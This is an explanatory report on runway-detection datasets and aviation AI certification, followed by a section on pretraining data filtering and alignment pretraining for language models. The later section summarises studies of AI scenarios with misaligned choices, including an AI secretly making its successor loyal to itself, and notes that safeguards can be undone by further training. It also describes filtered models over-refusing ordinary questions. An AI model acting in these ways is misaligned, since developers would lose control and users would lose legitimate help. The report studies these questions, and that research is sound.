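Public pictures of runways from an approaching aircraft are scarce, unlike the pictures of real roads that Hawkins's engineers could start from, so the main research dataset consists almost entirely of pictures generated from satellite imagery. Its developers had unusual control over the data because they chose every camera position and calculated most of the labels. But good results on such pictures may not carry over to pictures from a real camera.

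Vision-based landing works out an aircraft's position from pictures taken by a camera in its nose, and the first step is to find the runway. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second model finds the runway's corners inside the box, and the position is calculated from the corners using ordinary geometry. If the detector misses the runway or boxes a stretch of motorway instead, the later steps can't give a correct position. Aircraft can already land automatically, but the current method needs expensive installations and reduces the number of landings per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), named after its Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, proposes cameras as an addition, partly to prepare for flights with a single pilot.

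### Choosing camera positions inside a cone

Ducoffe and colleagues used Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery as a landscape from any camera position. They chose the positions using an approach cone with six parameters, three for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for how it is turned and tilted. The operational domain, which aviation documents call the operational design domain or ODD, is this cone with four restrictions. The runway must have the usual painted stripes at its start, the aircraft must be in the cone of only one runway, the whole runway must be visible, and the weather must be clear daylight.

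*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that Google Earth Studio cannot render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team limited the domain to conditions it could render. Narrowing the domain is legitimate, but a pilot or another device now has to keep the detector switched off in fog.

The training data has 14,433 pictures of 32 runways at 16 airports, about 451 for each runway. Ducoffe and colleagues chose the number per runway as a compromise, because thousands of pictures of one runway would be too similar and a few dozen would rarely include the extreme positions. They picked positions by adding random noise with a bell-curve distribution to the centre of each parameter's range.

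A bell curve has no limits, so some positions can fall outside the cone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 of LARD's training pictures and found only 7,868 of them, about 64%, inside the cone. They don't identify why the rest were outside, but the bell curve could explain much of the shortfall. If the limits for each of the five angles lay two standard deviations from the centre, each angle would be within its limits in about 95.4% of pictures, but all five would be within their limits in only about 79% (0.954⁵).

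Cappi and colleagues had examined the same dataset two years earlier and found that the training positions covered the whole cone. The two findings are compatible, because a dataset can cover all of its domain and also contain thousands of pictures from outside it. A team has to check both that every part of the domain has pictures and that every picture belongs to the domain. Dario and colleagues removed the pictures from outside the domain before training.

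The definition of the cone also seems to contain a contradiction. Ducoffe and colleagues measure distance from the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, and let the aircraft come as close as 0.08 nautical miles, or about 150 metres. At that distance, the aircraft is about 150 metres past the start of the runway. The domain requires the whole runway to be visible, but a forward-facing camera cannot show the part behind the aircraft. A reviewer can find such an error without a trained model by reading the definitions together.

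*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cone, partly because the old sampling method produced unrealistic landings. Sampling now stops 280 metres before the runway, which removes the contradiction. The dataset also moves from single-runway airports to 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have several runways, because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic.

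| Parameter | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km before the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km before the start of the runway |
| Vertical angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle of the path | up to 4° either way | up to 3° either way |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24°, then 18.5° close to the runway |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
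| Roll (wings tilted) | up to 10° | up to 30°, then 15°, then 10° as the runway nears |

The new cone is tighter mainly in the sideways angle and wider in most of the others, although Bougacha and colleagues describe it as tighter overall. They draw each parameter evenly from its range, so a steep bank occurs as often as level wings. This improves completeness but reduces representativeness, since most real approaches presumably stay close to the middle of the cone. To estimate how often a detector will fail in service, a team could give the generator recorded flight paths, which the new version accepts.

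### Labels from known geometry

Nobody has to draw boxes on the synthetic pictures. The generator stores the latitude, longitude and altitude of each runway corner and knows where it placed the camera. It first converts a corner's position into metres relative to the camera: x to the right and z straight ahead. The horizontal position in the picture is then

u = f × (x ÷ z) + c

where c is the centre of the picture and f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position works the same way. One set of corner coordinates is therefore enough to label any number of pictures of that runway.

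The method depends on accurate coordinates. For the new version, Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found errors that were usually a few metres and sometimes more. Different map services also place the same runway in slightly different spots. Their images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, so the focal length f is about 887 pixels. An error of five metres shifts a corner by less than one pixel from six kilometres away, and by about 16 pixels from 280 metres. The shift is the same fraction of the runway's apparent size at any distance. If the runway is 45 metres wide and the label is five metres too far to one side, a perfect detection has an intersection-over-union with the label of only 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8.

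To correct the coordinates, the team placed a virtual camera directly above each end of every runway, once for each source of imagery. They labelled the painted stripes in 500 of these pictures by hand, trained a detector to find the stripes in the rest, and converted its results back into coordinates. Other models are therefore trained and tested on labels produced by a model. If the detector consistently places the corners a metre too far to the left, the training and test labels will share that error, and no test on this data will reveal it. An independent survey of a few dozen runways would reveal the error.

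### Test results on synthetic pictures

LARD's test data consists of synthetic pictures of 79 runways at 40 airports that do not appear in the training data, and 103 pictures from real landings. Ducoffe and colleagues report 2,221 synthetic test pictures, but their total of 2,315 implies 2,212, the number that Dario and colleagues used.

Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and kept 1,458 pictures of five other runways for validation. They split the data by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would cause leakage. Splitting by airport would have been safer, because LARD counts the two ends of a landing strip as separate runways, which is presumably why 16 airports with one strip each have 32 runways. One end of a strip may therefore be in the training data and the other in the validation data, with the same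 concrete and surroundings. LARD 2.0 avoids this by putting half the airports in the training data and the rest in the test data.

On the synthetic test pictures, the detector's precision was 0.869 and its recall 0.781, counting a detection as correct if its overlap with the label was at least 0.7. Dario and colleagues report an error in 20.2% of the pictures, but each picture has one runway, so the recall alone would imply at least 21.9%. Either error rate is far too high for landing an aircraft, though the team built this small detector only to try out warning systems.

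One of those warning systems rejects any picture taken outside the approach cone. It rejected 20.5% of the test pictures. The detector was wrong on about 22% of the rejected pictures and about 20% of those inside the cone. This detector therefore fails almost as often inside the declared domain as outside it, and a crew would have gained very little by staying inside the cone.

Adding two more warning systems, one for unusual brightness or colour and one for unusual activity inside the model, did not help much either. Together the three caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures, and the error rate among the pictures they let through was still 17.7%. The systems did better on pictures that the team had deliberately damaged. At the highest level of artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the pictures, and the brightness-and-colour check rejected every picture,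 including those the detector got right.

Bougacha and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one kind of artificial picture works on another. They rendered views from the same camera positions with five sources: Google Earth Studio, the map services Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They planned about 30,000 pictures from each source, and about 110,000 in total passed quality checks for faults such as missing markings or a camera underground. They trained eleven detectors: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources.

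The detector trained on all the sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others, apparently because it had learned that simulator's runways and textures. A detector trained on either Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the ground, did well on pictures from the other but less well on those from the simulators. Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source. These results are decent evidence for mixing sources. They also show that a detector can fail when the rendering software changes, so there is little reason to assume it will work on pictures from a real camera.

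The new version also shows how a labelling rule can change a score. At a large airport, the aircraft may be inside the cone of one runway and just outside that of its neighbour. Bougacha and colleagues label the neighbour "extended" if no parameter exceeds twice its normal limit. They trained one detector on normal runways only and another on both kinds:

| Detector | Mean average precision, normal runways only | Mean average precision, both kinds | "Extended" runways found |
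|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal runways | 0.697 | 0.650 | 4,632 of 8,178 |
| Trained on both kinds | 0.627 | 0.694 | 7,808 of 8,178 |

Each detector does best under the rule it was trained for, because detecting an "extended" runway is a false alarm under one rule and a success under the other. Bougacha and colleagues propose a further score, which counts whichever set of "extended" runways gives the detector its best result. This makes detectors easier to compare, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim, because what counts as an error is decided after the detector has run. Whether detecting the neighbouring runway is an error depends on the aircraft. It may be harmless if the navigation system is already set to the correct runway, and dangerous if the aircraft steers towards whatever the detector finds.

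### The 103 real pictures

Neither Dario and colleagues nor Bougacha and colleagues tested their detectors on real pictures. Dario and colleagues left out LARD's real footage because they had trained only on synthetic pictures and did not want to adapt the detector. According to Bougacha and colleagues, the paper on YOLO-RWY, a detector designed for runways, reports significant gains on LARD's synthetic pictures and on both ordinary and difficult real ones. A safety argument would need a measure of how much worse a detector performs on real pictures than on synthetic ones, which a gain over another detector doesn't provide.

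The real set is also too small to give much assurance. It has 103 pictures of 38 runways. If a detector found the runway in every picture, its true miss rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence, even if the pictures were independent. They aren't, because some show the same runway. If each runway counts as a single piece of evidence, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

Ducoffe and colleagues took the pictures, with permission, from landing videos on the web and marked the runway's corners by hand. Most of the cameras were inside the cockpit, so the runway tends to be towards the bottom right of the picture, and parts of the aircraft can hide a corner. The videos don't record the aircraft's position. Ducoffe and colleagues reason that a landing commercial aircraft must be inside the approach cone. This is plausible, but nobody can check it the way Dario and colleagues checked the synthetic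 pictures.

Some of the real pictures show five runways that are also in the training data. This overlap is deliberate, though it would normally count as leakage. If a detector finds a runway in synthetic pictures but misses the same runway in real ones, the likely cause is the change of picture source rather than an unfamiliar airport. A team should leave these pictures out when it estimates how well a detector works at new airports.

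### The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have a joint working group on certifying machine learning in aviation. The group had not yet published its standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, when Cappi and colleagues applied its approach to LARD in 2024, so they relied on papers about the draft.

Cappi and colleagues describe a process in which engineers translate the conditions in which the whole aircraft system must work into properties of an image. For example, a range of weather becomes a range of brightness and contrast. Each property needs a reason, a range and, where it makes sense, a distribution. The engineers then write data quality requirements (Cappi and colleagues used four) and check the dataset against them.

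| Requirement | Meaning | Check on LARD | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply data good enough for the purpose | A visual comparison of synthetic and real pictures, with proper verification left for later | Whether detectors respond to both in the same way |
| Completeness | The data cover the operational domain by stated criteria | Plots of camera positions and airports | Rare combinations of parameters |
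| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's full range and match its specified distribution | A comparison of training and test pictures | Whether either set resembles real landings |
| Accuracy | The labels are faithful and unambiguous | Reliance on calculated corner positions | Errors in the stored coordinates |

The check for representativeness is the weakest. Cappi and colleagues assume that the test data represent the domain, then show that the training data look similar. But the same program generated the synthetic pictures in both sets, so they would look similar even if neither resembled a real approach. The comparison was still useful because it revealed that few pictures show the runway from close up, where it fills much of the frame.

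The definition of representativeness also has a loophole, because it treats each parameter separately. A dataset could pass with the right number of pictures taken in a steep bank and the right number taken close to the runway, but none taken in a steep bank close to the runway, which may well be one of the hardest combinations. The data also only have to match the *specified* distribution, which may itself be badly chosen.

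The draft process calls for dividing the data into trustworthy training, validation and test sets. It also calls for traceability from the domain to the data, to show that the data cover the whole domain, and from the data back to the domain, to remove whatever does not belong. Checking the data against the domain would have caught the pictures that Dario and colleagues found outside the cone.

### What EASA asks the applicant to show

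The aviation regulator EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but can apply it when certifying a particular product. It covers systems that assist a person and those that act under a person's supervision.

Under Issue 02, the applicant should define the parameters of the operational domain and then write requirements for the data. These requirements must cover the annotation process, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and the level of independence between training, validation and test data. ISO/PAS 8800 has much the same list for carmakers.

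The applicant then has to prove that the data meet the requirements. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), objectives DM-08 and LM-16 are among those that call for representative data and verification across every dimension of the domain. EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into small boxes called hypercubes, and then check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there.

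For LARD, this would be hard even with a coarse grid. Dividing each of the six cone parameters into five intervals makes 15,625 boxes, and Dario and colleagues had 7,868 training pictures inside the cone. Even if no two pictures fell into the same box, 7,757 boxes, or nearly half, would be empty, and this grid leaves out the time of day and the type of runway. Synthetic data has an advantage here because a generator can fill the empty boxes overnight, whereas filling them with real approaches would require thousands of flights, some at unsafe angles.

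EASA leaves the choice of method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting these objectives. This flexibility makes sense while the technology is changing, but two applicants can use different measures of completeness and both report that they met the objectives.

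EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and opened a three-month consultation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, is based on Issue 02 and schedules general rules first, then adaptations for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the proposal at first limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and bans safety-related systems that keep learning in service. The ban has a practical benefit for data, because the model in the aircraft remains the one the applicant tested.

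On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with no person present. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they selected and labelled their data and whether the data are representative. Regulators also need a way to judge the answers.

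### MLEAP's search for a measure

EASA had already paid for research into methods for measuring whether a dataset is complete and representative. The research was part of a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the project's final report.

The consortium began with more than 80 publications and tools and identified over fifteen factors that affect the two properties. It then tried the methods it considered applicable, first on toy datasets to make sure they worked, then on larger datasets its experimenters knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks.

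- **Speech recognition for air traffic control:** the model transcribes controllers' instructions despite noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese ones. The target was at most 10% of words wrong.
- **Visual inspection:** the model finds dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft. The target was 95% accuracy.
- **Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu):** the model has to reproduce large tables that list the right manoeuvre for each situation.

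The methods gave usable results for the tables and the pictures, but no helpful results for speech, which the consortium first converted into long lists of numbers. This is not surprising, because a table like the one for ACAS Xu has a few columns with known ranges, so engineers can see which parts are empty, but nobody can list all the ways a controller might pronounce an instruction.

Even where the methods worked, none measured completeness or representativeness directly, mostly because their inventors had designed them for other purposes. None could isolate any of the fifteen factors. For instance, a method may show that a dataset is unbalanced without showing whether the cause is how the team collected the data or how it defined the domain. The consortium calls the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and says that experts have to interpret it. It found the methods helpful for organising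 an assessment, though, and dismissed few of them outright.

It advises combining two sources of evidence. Before training, engineers use the operational domain to decide which data to collect. After training, they use the model's errors to find which data are missing. LARD shows why a team needs both. Ducoffe and colleagues got a clear sampling plan from the approach cone, but Dario and colleagues' detector failed about as often inside the cone as outside it, so the six cone parameters evidently leave out much of what makes a runway hard to find.

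### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

NPA 2025-07 is a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Article 10 of the Act sets the requirement for data. It has two main parts and applies to training, validation and test data.

One part concerns data management. Developers must address their design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and assess whether they have enough suitable data. They must look for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", a duty Waller quotes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation for the agency. They must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to close them.

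The other part covers the data themselves, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The qualification about errors was unavoidable, since no large dataset is free of them. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, so a developer who leaves 2% of labels wrong has to explain why a lower rate was not possible.

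For LARD, the design choices would include the shape of the cone, and the labelling step would be calculating the runway corners from coordinates. The main assumption would be that a detector responds to rendered satellite imagery as it does to a camera picture. The gaps would be night scenes, bad weather and real footage. A developer who generates the data still has to address all of these points, and VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says that synthetic data also need to be evaluated for quality, bias and representativeness.

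Article 10 does not bind aircraft makers directly. For products under aviation law, Article 108 of the Act instead obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, a task for which it relies on EASA's proposals. The evidence an applicant must eventually provide about a runway dataset will therefore depend on how EASA words its specifications.

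For systems that the Act does cover directly, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay also gives the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC more time to finish prEN 18284, a draft standard on the quality and governance of datasets. It is meant to turn Article 10 into requirements that developers can follow and auditors can check. Once the standard is final and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 10 it covers. Until then, they have to use the wording of the Act to argue that they comply.

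## Language models trained without hazardous text

Developers first pretrain a language model on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and papers, training it to predict each next token. They then post-train it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Most of a model's knowledge of viruses or chemistry comes from pretraining, so a developer who wants a model without certain knowledge can leave the relevant documents out of the pretraining data. This deliberately creates the kind of gap that the makers of the sign and runway detectors tried to fill.

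Developers can also try to remove knowledge after pretraining, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) calls this extremely hard, because the knowledge tends to come back after a little more training. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which the developer can't recall.

### Keywords, a classifier and a threshold

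A pretraining dataset has hundreds of millions of documents, and running a large model on all of them would take too much compute. A typical filter therefore starts with a keyword search and keeps every document that contains none of the keywords. A small model called a classifier then scores each of the others for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

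Here is an example with invented numbers. A dataset has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The keyword search flags 80,000 documents, including 950 of the hazardous ones.

| Filter (invented numbers) | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 950 | 50 | 79,050 |
| Keywords, then classifier with a low threshold | 900 | 100 | 30,000 |
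| Keywords, then classifier with a high threshold | 600 | 400 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold removes 300 more hazardous documents but also 26,000 more harmless ones, or about 87 for each hazardous one. Most of the harmless documents would be ordinary biology and medicine, because those fields use the same words as the hazardous documents. If the dataset has 100,000 ordinary biology and medicine documents, the low threshold could remove nearly a third of them.

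The number of missed documents also understates the problem, because the same fact can appear in several documents. If a fact is in five documents and the filter has a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With a 40% miss rate, it is 92%. These figures are rough, because the model may need more than one document to learn the fact and similar documents tend to get similar scores. Still, they explain why developers who care about a particular hazard accept losing a lot of harmless scientific text.

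### *Deep Ignorance*: the same model with and without the documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. A second was trained on data from a "strong" filter, which removed every document with at least two listed keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. A third was trained on data from a "weak" filter, which worked the same way in the main phase but passed the flagged documents to a classifier in the final phase, and so removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

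The classifier's threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removed documents with as little as about a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of the final-phase documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on the same amount of text. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the compute used for training.

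O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would probably also know. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

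| Model | Hazard-related questions, options visible | Hazard-related questions, options hidden | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the options are hidden. The first test has 868 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the drop from 43% is real, but the difference between the two filters may be due to chance. The weak filter's gain in general knowledge comes mostly from one test of guessing the last word of a passage, so it is little evidence of a broader improvement.

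A weakness of the test is that the filter's keywords came from papers collected by the same project that wrote the questions. Both the filter and the test would miss any hazardous knowledge that the project overlooked, just as night scenes can be missing from both training and test data. The results show that a filter can remove a body of knowledge that somebody has already identified, but O'Brien and colleagues say that they did not attempt to identify it themselves.

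### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic.

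They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that a determined group could do more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they did not test this.

Later work is less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Filtered models regained their ability to predict medical text after a small amount of further training, though they needed more if the developers had also trained them against the subject during pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed with relatively little effort in models that process protein sequences. These results don't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting text in a field is easier than answering expert questions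 about it. But researchers who claim that filtering is durable need to specify which ability the model still lacked, what kind of model it was, and how much further training it had received.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appear in the summary of a scientific paper. When they supplied the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could therefore find what its developers left out of the training data. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack tested.

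A model trained without hazardous text can still use such text when given access to it. How serious this is depends on the hazard. People who can already find the text themselves gain less from a model that relays it. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer could give trusted researchers a version with access to a restricted library of hazardous text and everyone else a version without it.

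### Anthropic's filter and a misleading classifier test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of recognising such text. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

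With the filter they chose, accuracy on hazard-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the measurable knowledge when the answer options were visible and 100% when they were hidden. Comparing the two experiments is risky because the models, questions and filters all differ. Anthropic's filter made a useful reduction but left about two thirds of the measurable knowledge in place. Tests of general knowledge, prose, code and natural science showed no significant drop.

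Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their filtering classifiers, so they had a language model write some, both harmful and harmless. The best classifier on these documents was a large model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Running it on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so they tried it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute and scored 0.94. The two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge.

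Chen and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, since real web pages and papers differ from documents a model writes on request. The runway detector trained only on X-Plane pictures had the same problem. A sample of real documents labelled by experts would have been a better test and would also have given an estimate of how much hazardous text the filter missed. The team discovered the mistake only because they trained whole models to check.

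### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to reduce the loss of harmless science by filtering individual tokens. If a news article about farming has one sentence on disease, a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. A token filter lets the model train on everything except that sentence. They used medicine as the stand-in for hazardous text, as *DETER* did, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

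For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. This advantage grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. This measure somewhat overstates the effect of token filtering, because the filter acts directly on how well the model predicts such text. Stronger evidence is that the token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

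The finding on size is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested. Applying it to weapons research in those models is still an extrapolation, since the subject tested has clearer boundaries.

Label errors limit how well any filter can work. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter if they lowered its threshold, though this discarded more text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead trains the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a designated group of parameters, which the developer can then remove. This method tolerated label errors better than filtering but needed more computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic described a related method that puts sensitive knowledge in modules the developer can switch on or off.

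### Does a model have to know harmful text to refuse it?

A common objection to filtering is that a model trained without harmful material can't recognise it, and so can't learn to refuse requests for it. O'Brien et al. discuss evidence for this from two earlier studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training.

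Rathi and Radford tested whether the objection applies to knowledge. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, but not noticeably more ordinary ones. Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a remark is abusive. However, the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about another.

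In the same test, the model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The objection therefore has some merit for document filtering, which *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic used, but fails for the other kind of filter.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on detailed scientific knowledge than on behaviours such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime. They reason that the knowledge comes from a small number of documents and a model can't easily work it out without them, whereas the behaviours need no special knowledge and can be learned from almost any text. This distinction fits most of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

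*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. A model trained only on pictures that a filter had judged safe still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. The rate rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe pictures.

A filtered model doesn't have to refuse every dangerous request itself, because a detector can block requests before they reach it. A model that answers a dangerous question with nonsense also does less harm than one that answers correctly. Neither safeguard helps if the user supplies the information.

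### Documents about how AI behaves

Pretraining data also contain many texts about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deception. If a model learns from these texts how an AI is expected to act, the choice of documents could affect how it behaves as well as what it knows.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, which removed 9.3% of the documents in the main phase. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary data. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems either behaving badly or considering it and deciding against it.

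They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives each model's share of misaligned choices before any post-training. A choice is misaligned if it goes against what the developers intend.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching artificial documents | Scenarios without |
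|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of well-chosen text had a much larger effect than removing 9%. The test in the first column is lenient, because the model trained on thousands of documents about each scenario. The test in the second column is stricter, but a single language model wrote both sets of scenarios from similar books and articles.

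All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad stories now also did better than the ordinary one, so the theory that bad stories make bad AI is at most partly right. Training on the good stories also lowered scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. Choosing between two written answers is weak evidence of how a model would act, since models this small can't carry out long tasks in which they might deceive someone.

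Larger models were easier to divert from their earlier training than these results suggest. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fairness rules, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. In later tests where the fairest and cheapest crews differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

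Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in conversation, so a developer who only interviewed them would not have noticed the difference. The task is artificial, and Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, but a change from 90% to 13% is hard to attribute to chance. In post-training data, which for some chatbots include users' ratings, 2% of examples could easily reward the wrong behaviour.

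AI companies have reported mixed results on their own models. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear when the model later learns to reason at length. But they also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that documents about Claude's intended values improved its conduct in situations it had not trained on, and that the improvement could survive later training.

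Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments on right and wrong into about 10% of the documents for a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding the comments from the start of pretraining improved the model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding them only at the end did not. Masking out the harmful documents without adding comments did not improve those choices either. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of their benefit from documents added in the last tenth of pretraining or later, and nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

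### What the EU code asks for and what developers disclose

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. The drafters assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

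BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code lists filtering and cleaning training data among the safety measures that may be appropriate, alongside changing a model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and safety measures before it puts a model on the market. Listing filtering as an option is sensible because its effect varies so much. But a company can apparently name filtering as a safety measure without meeting any set standard for how much hazardous text the filter catches.

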